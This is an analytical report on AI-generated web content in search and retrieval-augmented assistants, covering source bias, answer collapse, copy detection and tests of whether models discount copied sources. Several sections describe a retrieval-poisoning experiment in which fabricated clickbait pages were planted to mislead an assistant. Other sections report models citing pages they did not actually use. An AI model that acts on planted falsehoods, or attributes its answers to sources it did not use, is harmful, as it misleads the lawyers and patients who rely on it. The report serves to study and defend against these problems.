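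The pool grew from ten pages to 30 but gained no new sources, because every added page was based on the same ten originals. Agreement among the added pages is therefore not independent evidence that their claims are correct.

Suppose each AI-written page blended three originals (the paper doesn't give the number). Each original would then feed an average of six of the 20 new pages. An error found on only one original, if it survived the rewriting, would appear on about seven of the 30 pages. Its share of the pool would rise from 10% to about 23%, and a reader looking for confirmation would find about six more pages that repeated it.

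AI-written pages may help someone who asks a single question and trusts the answer, since they are more often correct. But they make the answer harder to check, because a second page is less likely to be independent of the first. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy". Their three rates don't count distinct sources, so they inferred the loss of diversity from the AI share. That inference is sound here only because they knew where every added page came from.

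### When the added pages were false

In the adversarial condition, GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait pages without seeing the originals, then replaced names and facts with plausible but wrong ones. GPT-5-mini still judged 38% of these pages correct.

Bad pages never filled more than 0.1% of the language-model ranker's top-ten places. With BM25, they filled 14% of the places when they made up a third of the pool, 24% at half and 19% at two-thirds. The paper describes this as 19% to 24% of the bad documents getting in, but the figures are shares of the top ten. In the last round, 19% of ten places is about two pages, or under a tenth of the 20 bad pages. GPT-5-nano cited almost none of the bad pages in its answers.

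The accuracy figures are weak evidence for Yu and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial pages harmed the answers whichever ranker was used. With BM25, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. But with the language-model ranker, accuracy ranged from 66.6% to 69.0% across the reported rounds, although almost no bad pages were reaching the answers, so swings of about two points apparently happen by chance. For the same reason, the two-point gain in the search-optimised condition is weak evidence of improvement.

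The language model may have ranked the pages low because clickbait written without sources answered the questions poorly, rather than because it recognised falsehoods. It also had ten real pages to choose from for every question. The Abu Dhabi team's planted pages had little such competition and often got through.

### Source bias

Neural search models, which compare meanings rather than words, tend to rank an AI-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning. This is called source bias.

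Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Meta's Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages. Human judges who compared samples nearly always found the two versions equally relevant to the question. The researchers then ran searches on a mix of the originals and the rewrites.

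One neural model, ANCE, put the relevant human-written abstract first for 15.3% of the questions and its AI rewrite first for 24.7%. The other three neural models also favoured the rewrites, in both collections. BM25 put the human version first more often, for 26.7% of the questions against 21.0% for the rewrite, but showed no difference at first place when ChatGPT had done the rewriting. The bias was stronger in re-rankers, which reorder the results of a first search, and one put the AI version first about twice as often as the original.

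The gap narrows further down the list. ANCE's relative advantage for AI text was 47% at first place but 14% over the top five, so source bias should matter more to a person who opens only the top result than to an assistant that reads ten passages. A faithful rewrite gives the reader the same facts, but it can outrank its root source, which makes the claim harder to trace.

### Where the bias comes from

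Dai and colleagues suggested that AI text ranks well because it is predictable. AI text has low perplexity, meaning that a language model can predict its words well. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this explanation, arguing that search models built on language models overrate predictable documents.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, traced the bias to training instead. Neural search models often go through general training without human labels, then fine-tuning on questions paired with relevant passages, commonly from MS MARCO. Dai and colleagues had tested only fine-tuned models, so Xion and Nejdl tested four models before and after fine-tuning, using the same abstracts and Wikipedia passages.

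The model Contriever shows the effect most clearly. Before fine-tuning, it ranked the human abstract first for 27.7% of questions and the AI rewrite first for 22.7%. These figures were 24.0% and 31.0% after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. Training on human-written Wikipedia passages made it strongly favor human text, 41.7% to 14.6%, while training on AI rewrites of those passages made it favor AI text, 36.7% to 22.1%.

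The paper's abstract overstates the results when it claims that MS MARCO training "consistently shifts" rankings towards AI text. In eight comparisons, covering four models on two collections, the number favouring AI text at first place rose from four before this training to seven after it. But in three of the eight, the training moved the model towards human text, because the model had started with an extreme lean towards AI text. Xion and Nejdl also measured each passage's predictability using the model's own internal layers. The more predictable passage of a pair got the higher relevance score only about half the time, as it would by chance.

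Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, reached a similar conclusion with 13 search models and 14 collections. The five models that had been fine-tuned for relevance at large scale all favoured AI text in every collection, though some of the differences were too small to rule out chance. On average, AI rewrites took about 62% of the top five places in a collection of Covid-19 research, with higher places weighted more heavily. The share was 59% for financial questions, 54% for a medical collection and 53% for MS MARCO itself.

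Huang and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the training data. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are on average more predictable than the rest of the collection, just as AI text is more predictable than human text. A model can therefore learn to score passages on fluency as well as relevance. When the researchers drew the irrelevant training examples from this more predictable group too, the AI share of the top five results fell from about 55% to 51%, but search quality also fell. Predictability by itself had a very weak correlation with the ranking scores, which fits Xion and Nejdl's result. Huang and colleagues call this kind of training a plausible contributor to source bias, not its only cause.

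Among the general-purpose models that many organisations use to search their own documents, one favoured human text in 12 of the 14 collections, and another favoured AI text in 13. A hospital or law firm could get either bias, depending on which model it chose.

### Keyword search and AI-written queries

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, casts doubt on the idea that keyword search favours human text and so could be used to counter source bias. The researchers tested four keyword formulas, including BM25, on eight collections in which Llama 3 had rewritten every document. With questions written by people, the formulas favoured the human documents throughout, though the difference was sometimes tiny. They then had GPT-4 reword the questions and searched again.

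The advantage of human-written documents shrank in every collection. According to the paper, the formulas tend to rank AI-written documents higher in this case, but they did so in only 16 of the 32 combinations of formula and collection. BM25 did so in three of the eight collections, and by a negligible margin in one of them.

Keyword formulas rank pages higher when they share more words with the query, whoever wrote them. This explains why BM25 ranked the AI-written pages so highly in the Naver experiment, where the instructions for writing them included distinctive keywords from pages that already ranked well on Google. An assistant may also reword a lawyer's question before searching the index, and an AI-written page may match that wording better than a court's own document does.

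### Answers turned into pages

In the Naver experiment, the AI-written pages were based on the original pages, never on an assistant's answers. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated an assistant retrieving text based on its own output. Druck and Smith both work for the search-marketing firm Graphite. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the method these assistants use, and the title alludes to model collapse.

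The researchers used 1,019 questions with no single right answer. Some asked for comparisons ("Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?") and others for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. The first sources were pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in January 2026. In each round, a model wrote ten answers from its sources, then expanded one or more of them into online articles, which could serve as sources in the next round.

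The simulation had three designs. In "Replace All", the new articles replaced every source after each round. In "Replace One", a single new article replaced one original per round. In "Search", the most realistic design, each new article joined a growing pool, and a search tool picked ten passages from it. A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things, and an advice question did when a model judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases of each other.

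| Design | Model | Type of question | Questions | Collapsed at start | Collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | Comparison | 101 | 3% | 88% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | Comparison | 101 | 3% | 88% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | Comparison | 60 | 3% | 80% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Comparison | 60 | 2% | 92% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | Comparison | 101 | 2% | 77% |
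| Search | GPT-5.2 | Comparison | 742 | 7% | 74% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | Advice | 102 | 8% | 83% |

Across all the experiments, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. Answers didn't collapse when the researchers added no articles, but a single article was often enough to cause collapse. After one article replaced one original, 23% of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% after articles replaced every source.

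The answers settled on a particular list partly by chance. Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times and got different final lists. When they asked for the best video games of all time, Half-Life was in all ten answers at first and had disappeared by the tenth round. A user who repeated a question after a collapse would get the same list every time and could easily mistake that consistency for a settled opinion.

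Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, the company's own version of the paper, examines why one article had so much influence. The model cited articles based on its own answers 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for original pages that a detector classed as AI-written and 7.4% for those classed as human-written. Even among pages that GPT-5.2 had rated 5 out of 5 for directness, organisation and relevance, the rates were 38.2% for articles based on the model's answers and 13.3% for the original pages.

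Druck and Smith interpret this as models favouring their own output, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of content and style. Another possible explanation is that each new article summarised an answer drawn from all the other sources, so it covered the question more completely than any one of them. Druck and Smith could test this by adding a summary of the same sources written by a person or another model. The Naver results are uncertain for the same reason, since GPT-5-nano wrote both the pages and the answers. When AI-written pages made up 43% of BM25's top ten, they received 56% of the citations.

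### Graphite's interest and its source figures

Like Peec AI, Graphite sells advice on visibility in AI search and has a stake in striking results. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* pointed this out and added that the study doesn't prove that real AI search is already collapsing. Druck and Smith accept the second point and have published their raw data so other researchers can check the results.

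The same caution applies to Graphite's count of AI-written sources. Using the detector GPTZero, Druck and Smith classed 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. The Northwestern audit put ChatGPT's share at 7.3%. Part of the gap arises because Graphite counted pages labelled "Mixed" as AI-generated, while the audit left out its detector's doubtful category. The difference in questions probably explains more of it. Most of Graphite's questions compared things such as products and businesses, which attract marketing lists, while health and politics questions lead to different sites. In January, 41.1% of the sources for Graphite's comparison questions were classed as AI-generated, against 20.6% for its advice questions.

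Graphite has also estimated the AI share of new articles at 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release, 48% within two years, and around half since early 2025 (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). An index also holds older pages, so its overall AI share should be lower. The last rounds of the Naver experiment, with two-thirds AI text, therefore had a higher AI share than today's web as a whole. The stage with one-third AI text is closer to today's web, and AI-written pages took 43% to 45% of the top ten at that stage.

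### Specialist questions, live search and errors that spread

All these experiments began with a reasonable supply of real sources. Every question in the Naver experiment had ten pages from Google, about half of them right, whereas a question in a data void may have only a few pages. The collections that Huang and colleagues used in 2026 covered medicine and finance but not court rules, and the AI texts in them were meant to keep the meaning of the originals. In Graphite's results, questions were less likely to collapse when the first answers named a wider variety of things. The correlation was modest, but if it holds elsewhere, questions with few possible answers are more likely to collapse.

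Live search engines also use signals that the simulations lacked, and they act against spam, as StateGlobe's fall on Google suggests. Graphite studied Google's results in June 2025 and found that the share of articles it could confidently class as AI-written ranged from 4.5% for food to 14.1% for productivity. By then, about half of new articles were AI-written. The two measures differ, because one covers new articles and the other covers whatever ranks well, but the gap suggests that Google was holding AI text back at that time, not amplifying it. An assistant with its own index might not hold it back. OpenAI told Axios that it is "constantly refining" its indexing and ranking, but gave no details that outsiders could test.

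The most important thing these studies leave out is how errors spread. Yu and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, but every AI-written page in their search-optimised condition was one step from the originals, so a mistake in an answer could never become a source for the next one. Druck and Smith passed text through as many as 30 rounds, but they left out factual questions, which would include those about drug doses or filing deadlines, because responses should agree on the one correct answer anyway.

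A researcher could combine the two designs by putting a false rule on one of ten pages, letting a model answer questions, turning the answers into new pages and repeating the process. They would record how many answers stated the false rule in each round. They could also add a correct page from the court or regulator halfway through, to see whether it displaced the false rule or ranked below the copies.

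## Methods for telling copies from independent sources

In the ranking experiments, the researchers knew where every added page came from. A reader of ordinary web pages has to work this out, and the best clue is often a shared mistake. The CIA's reporting and the forged Niger contract contained the same impossible weekday, and a Fresno judge's ruling left out the same space as a lawyer's brief. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, a 2009 database paper by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, turned this kind of evidence into a calculation to help combine conflicting lists from many websites, some of which had copied from others.

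### Shared errors and shared truths

A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two people who research it separately will often both find the right answer but will rarely make the same mistake, so agreement on the right answer is weak evidence of copying and a shared mistake is stronger evidence.

Suppose an independently researched page gives a wrong value 20% of the time, and 50 wrong values are equally likely. Two such pages are both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and when both are wrong they give the same value one time in 50, so they share an error with probability 0.04 / 50 = 0.0008. If the second page instead copies the first 80% of the time, it copies an error with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

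| What the two pages give | Probability if independent | Probability if the second copies 80% of the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong value | 0.0008 | 0.16 | 200 |
| The same right value | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Different values | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

Each observation multiplies the odds of copying by the ratio in the last column. Dong and colleagues assumed at the start of their tests that any two sources had a 20% chance of being dependent. One shared error raises this probability to about 98%, while ten shared right values raise it only to about 61%. It takes 29 shared right values to raise the odds as much as one shared error. Each disagreement divides the odds by five, so one shared error and two disagreements give a probability of about 67%.

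The calculation depends on knowing which values are wrong. If the reader decides that by majority vote, copies distort the result. Dong and colleagues' program therefore works in rounds. It guesses which values are right, uses shared errors to estimate which sources copied, gives copied values less weight, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing. If a page is known to copy another 80% of the time, its agreement with that page counts as a fifth of a vote.

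A test of the program used author lists for 1,263 computing books from 877 online bookshops, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers. A simple majority vote got 71 right. Allowing for copying raised this to 83, and also weighting the shops by accuracy and counting similar author lists as partly in agreement raised it to 89. A vote among only the ten shops that the program estimated to be the most copied was right just 58% of the time, so repetition across many sites is a poor reason to trust a page.

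The method needs many facts to compare. Dong and colleagues looked for copying only between shops with at least ten books in common, but two web pages about one filing rule may share only a date and a sentence. Copiers can also avoid detection by mixing random values into the copied data. In a simulation with 25 other sources, it took about 500 colluding copiers to overturn one true value if they copied 80% of their data, but only six if they copied half and filled in the rest at random.

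### Errors that pages share without copying

The ratio of 200 assumes that independent authors scatter their mistakes across 50 wrong values, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. On questions about Colombian law, models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

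If two models wrote the two pages in the example and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, they would share an error with probability 0.024 even without copying. The ratio would fall from 200 to about seven, or to about five if they agreed in 87% of those cases. These rates come from tests with a few fixed options, so models may well agree less often on open questions. But any popular misconception causes the same problem, and Dong and colleagues extended their model so that sharing a common wrong value counts as weaker evidence of copying than sharing a rare one.

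This weakness matters less for counting sources than for finding the root source. Pages that repeat one model's misconception aren't independent confirmation, so a program that merged them would give the right count. But somebody looking for the root source would be searching for a page that doesn't exist.

The same correlation limits the value of asking several assistants. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

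Agreement between models is much better evidence that a cited work exists. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 95.6% of the titles that three or more models produced for the same prompt matched real publications, nearly six times the rate for titles that only one model produced. This fits Dong and colleagues' reasoning, since there are practically unlimited wrong titles to invent and two models are unlikely to invent the same one. Agreement becomes weaker evidence once somebody publishes an invented title, because several models may then find or learn it. Some fabricated references already have their own entries in Google Scholar.

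### Copies in new words

Programs usually find copies by comparing wording. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, broke 200,000 English news articles into overlapping five-word sequences and linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. In a sample of 150 links, most were news-agency stories or articles shared by outlets with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login notices.

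The method linked 92% of reprints that the researchers had lightly edited, but none of the 600 copies that language models had reworded (200 from each of three models).

Metales and colleagues then compared details instead. Their test lists the names, dates, figures and quotations in the later article and measures the share that don't appear in the earlier one. If that share is under 40%, the test counts the later article as a copy. It caught between 81% and 91% of the reworded articles, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged one of 100 articles that journalists had reported independently. When the researchers told a model to add invented names and figures, the test caught 74% of the copies.

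The test caught only 11 of 63 ordinary news articles by different outlets that drew on the same source, probably because journalists add facts of their own to an agency story. It also ignores what a sentence states about its details, so an article in which a minister confirms something can look like a copy of one in which the minister denies it.

### A tracing procedure

A reader can combine these clues in six steps:

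1. Split the assistant's answer into claims that could be true or false separately.
2. Follow each citation to its page, then follow that page's own citations, until a page cites nothing.
3. Date each page from web archives, from the page itself and from events it mentions.
4. Merge pages that share errors, unusual details or wording.
5. Count the root sources that remain.
6. Look for the primary document, such as the rule, judgment, trial record or dataset, and read it.

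Google's answer about Pennsylvania is a good test because the documents are public. The answer said that a rule existed, that it covered all court submissions, that it required disclosure of AI use and that it applied from August 2024. Even if a lawyer found the other three claims false, they would still need to know about the disclosure claim, since some courts in the state do require disclosure.

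Google's answer can be traced back no further than Paxton's blog post, because the post's Pennsylvania bullet cites nothing. Searching for more pages with the claim could only turn up repetitions, such as Twinladder's, until it found a page that named an order.

The stored copy of Paxton's post has no date, but the post was probably written in the first half of 2025, unless it is a revision of an older one. It opens with "As 2025 unfolds" and lists a New York deadline in the third quarter of that year. Its author was therefore describing a rule supposedly months old and must have taken the rule's date from somewhere or made it up.

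Paxton, Twinladder and Google's answer all say a Pennsylvania AI rule took effect in August 2024, but no known rule did. The shared date, like the shared wording, puts them in one group. Together they count as one known root source, which gives no evidence.

Searching for primary documents can help show whether a rule is real. For Butler County's affidavit, the court's president judge signed an administrative order on 10 September 2024, according to JD Supra, and the Pennsylvania Bulletin published it on 21 September. The order came with a form for filers to attach. A statewide rule should have left similar records, including an order from the state supreme court, but nobody has produced such an order.

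A careful reader would apply the same steps to the denial. Above the Law relied on Brian Alenduff's tracker, Legal AI Governance, so the article and the tracker count as one source. The American Bar Association's survey appears to be a separate source. Both are secondary, so the reader would still need to search the Bulletin's issues from around August 2024.

The tracing also identifies rules that do apply. Ropes & Gray's tracker lists a November 2025 order in which a federal magistrate judge in the state's Middle District required lawyers and unrepresented parties in a case before her to disclose and certify their use of generative AI.

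### What automated checks can and can't catch

Most automated methods do one of these steps, and many answer a different question from whether the sources are independent.

Reference checkers look up a cited work in databases to see whether it exists. Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database of AI errors in court, has built a checker called PelAIkan, according to his site. A good checker doesn't accept a citation just because its link works. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) found that 29 of 100 fabricated citations in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, carried an identifier that led to an unrelated paper. A real work cited with the wrong author or year also looks much like an invented one, though *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two. People therefore still have to review the results. *Testing Our Foundations*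 (2026) started with 464 suspect references in computing education papers and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, though the researchers were deliberately cautious.

Support checkers compare a sentence with the page it cites. They would catch an answer that misreported its source, but they would pass Google's Pennsylvania answer because it followed Paxton's wording closely. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) therefore records support separately from the relationship between a source and its subject, such as a commercial interest.

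Even a page that supports an answer may not be its source, because an assistant can answer from what it learned in training and then attach a suitable link. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a detector for this but reports that it is not yet accurate enough to use. Conversely, *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) found that documents an AI agent visited but did not cite could influence its answer, so a reader who traces only the listed citations may miss a source that shaped the answer.

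Retraction flags are reliable where they exist, but most of the assistants in the Graz trial missed at least some of them. A flag also marks only the retracted paper. When Cureus retracted its article on dark circles, pages that had already repeated it received no flag. AI-text detectors miss some AI writing and can't show whether anyone copied a claim.

Signed provenance records are a newer approach. C2PA, an open standard for these records, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed a file and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check whether the file has changed since. The record can identify the signer and the tools used, including an AI generator, but it can't show that the content is true, so Paxton could have signed its false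 bullet.

Signatures are also easy to lose. Retyping or paraphrasing a paragraph creates a new text without the old record, and claims usually spread between web pages this way. A missing signature means little while most pages have none. There appears to be no published test of C2PA on the legal or medical pages that assistants cite. A plain label can partly serve the same purpose and takes almost no effort to add. Charlotin's database marks one of its case summaries as written by Google's Gemini 2.5, so readers know which sentences to check against the judgment.

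Companies such as NewsGuard rate news sites for reliability, and a chatbot could use such scores to choose its sources or warn about them. That might work against a large junk site, but many AI-written pages in the Northwestern audit came from sites that the engines cited only once or twice, which raters are unlikely to have examined. A good rating can also mislead because it applies to the whole site. PubMed Central deserves a good rating but still holds papers with fabricated references.

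Repetition may also influence models more than a source's reputation does. Metales and colleagues cite a study by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred institutional sources until the prompt repeated a less credible source's information. In Metales and colleagues' own tests, putting the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News on the reports didn't make models more likely to believe a claim. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes scoring each page for each question by whether its publisher has a material interest in the answer. A page from a company selling legal AI would probably score high on a question about AI rules, but the score is only for ordering pages for human review and isn't the probability that a page is false.

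Provenance graphs, which link an answer to the statements behind it and those statements to their documents, come closest to the tracing procedure. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) records which extracted statements produced an answer and how they were combined, and links each statement to its exact source text. In a test on 400 cases, it exposed mistakes in extraction and in the queries even where the final answer was right. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) applies the idea inside an organisation, with records that show an auditor which evidence supports a claim, which model version drafted the text and which person approved it.

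A graph that begins with the retrieved documents may still not reach the root source. The medical system in *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) merges duplicate claims and records every supporting paper, so that a recommendation can reflect "multiple independent sources". However, separate papers may come from one clinical trial, and a list of papers doesn't show this unless it also includes the trial behind each one.

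Closed collections, such as the one OpenEvidence uses, restrict an assistant to selected documents. They keep out vendor blogs and sites such as StateGlobe, but not false references inside the selected papers. Tools marketed to professionals don't necessarily work this way. Charlotin lists an Australian solicitor who in 2024 gave a court a list of authorities that included a fabricated case. The list came from the AI research module in his practice software, and he hadn't checked it.

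The table applies each method to Google's Pennsylvania answer. The results are inferred from the documents, since nobody has reported running these tools on that answer.

| Method | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Reference checker | Passes, because the link leads to a real page |
| Support checker | Passes, because the page contains the claim |
| Retraction flag | Nothing to find, because blogs seldom issue formal retractions |
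| AI-text detector | May flag the post, but can't show whether the rule exists |
| Signed record | Could confirm that Paxton published the post |
| Site rating | Might lower the post's rank, if anyone has rated the site |
| Provenance graph | Leads to Paxton and ends there |
| Copy detection | Groups Twinladder with Paxton |
| Closed collection of court rules | Finds no statewide rule, so the answer should leave it out |

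### Whether assistants discount copies

An assistant could merge copies itself if its model took account of which pages depend on others. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested this with 100 claims about invented places, people and things, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. For each claim, a model read five pages that all went back to one weak source, such as an anonymous post whose author admitted to guessing. Seven of the 12 models called the claim established in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five did so in at most 5%, and they usually accepted matching claims backed by independent primary records.

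A stricter test removed the admission of guesswork. All pages used the same neutral style, and each set came in two versions that differed only in which pages cited which. The pages traced back to one origin in one version and to two in the other.

| Model | Called the claim established, one origin (of 100) | Called the claim established, two origins (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
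| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only the top three changed their answers decisively. Claude Sonnet and Haiku had done well in the easier test because they reacted to the weak source's wording. Reacting to wording helps little against a page like Paxton's, which states its false rule with full confidence. The 12 models don't include the newest releases, and other models may do better. The test also gave every model the citation links, but most web pages that copy a claim don't link to the page they took it from.

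Models can often detect the dependence but then fail to account for it in their answers. Asked directly, GPT-4o correctly judged 97 of the 100 weak cases. When it wrote a summary and then answered from that summary alone, it called 76 of the claims established. Attaching its own verdict to the summary reduced that number to three.

A medical test found the same gap. A single clinical trial often leads to several papers, and *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models count them as separate studies. In an example about the migraine drug erenumab, GPT-5.5 recognised in all ten attempts that a paper from another trial was the independent one. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it counted a later paper from the original trial as independent corroboration all five times. In two later sets of papers, an instruction to group evidence by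 trial cut this mistake from four times in five to none. Only a handful of drugs and conditions were used to test this point, but the papers are real, and careful reviewers are trained to avoid this error.

Warning a model that its sources are copies can make it reject true claims as well as false ones. Metales and colleagues told models that several identical news reports were reprints of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rejected every invented claim, but it also rejected the true ones. Without a warning, it often accepted a claim from a single report. It treated the note as a sign of falsehood, when copying only means that the extra reports add no evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) also observed that an instruction can reduce the weight a model gives to evidence that isn't a copy.

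Removing copies before a model reads the reports can reduce the share of copied lies it accepts. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues gave four models only the earliest report from each group of copies. The share of copied lies that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. With a better copy detector and 15,084 real articles containing inserted claims, the model phi4 accepted 9% of copied lies, down from more than half.

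Simply counting the groups was much worse. The wording detector missed 8% of lightly edited copies, so if a lie had ten copies, there was a 57% chance that at least one would look like a second source. A publisher can raise that chance by making more copies. None of these methods helps against two outlets that agree on a lie and write it up separately.

### Who pays for tracing

Tracing every claim in an answer can take longer than the assistant saves, but readers can reduce that time by tracing only the claims that will go into a filing or change a treatment. If an answer contains ten claims and each takes 15 minutes to trace, checking them all takes two and a half hours, which is more than the assistant saved if it saved one hour. If only two of those claims will affect a filing or treatment, tracing them takes half an hour.

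The objection also depends on every reader starting from scratch. If 200 lawyers each spent 15 minutes on the Pennsylvania rule, they would spend 50 hours learning what one person could have recorded once. Jiao and colleagues tested a version of this division of labour, in which one model judged whether a claim's sources were independent and four cheaper models wrote answers from a briefing and that verdict. With correct verdicts, the four models called none of 400 weak claims established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. They repeated the mistake in 159 of 164 cases when the verdict was wrong, so the single check has to be accurate.

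Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Dong and colleagues' copy detection took 28 seconds for about 24,000 bookshop listings on an ordinary 2009 computer, and the most accurate version took just over three minutes. An assistant needs to compare only the few pages it has retrieved, which is far easier than comparing pages across the whole web. Dropping the copies also shortens the text the model has to read.

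Publishers can check a claim most easily because its author should already know where it came from. A link to the court order would have settled the Pennsylvania question in a minute, or stopped Paxton from publishing the bullet. But the publishers who cause the most trouble have the least reason to check, and even careful ones miss errors. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with made-up references at three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Many authors and reviewers at these conferences study the models that produce such references.

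Search engine companies are best placed to group copies and identify the earliest, because they have records of when their crawlers first saw a page and which older pages it resembles. Google could have shown that its sources for the Pennsylvania answer included a vendor's post with no citation. Makers of assistants could use these records to report how many origins the pages behind an answer have. A line such as "two pages, one known origin, no court document found" would show a lawyer where to look next.

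Courts mostly hold the professional responsible for checking citations. The National Law Review reports that Florida's amended rule lets judges sanction a signer whose filing doesn't match the certificate. In 2024, Spain's Constitutional Court ruled on a lawyer who had cited 19 invented judgments and blamed a database error. The court held that the origin of the false citations didn't matter because the lawyer had a duty to check them, according to Charlotin's database.

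Making lawyers responsible for checking their sources is a sensible way to decide who answers for a false filing, since the client and the judge can't check the research in advance. But it is an inefficient way to find copies, because a lawyer or doctor sees only a few pages at a time and often can't tell which came first. The makers of search engines and AI assistants should group copies together, because they can do it once for everyone. Professionals can judge whether the primary document applies, so they should read it before acting on a claim.
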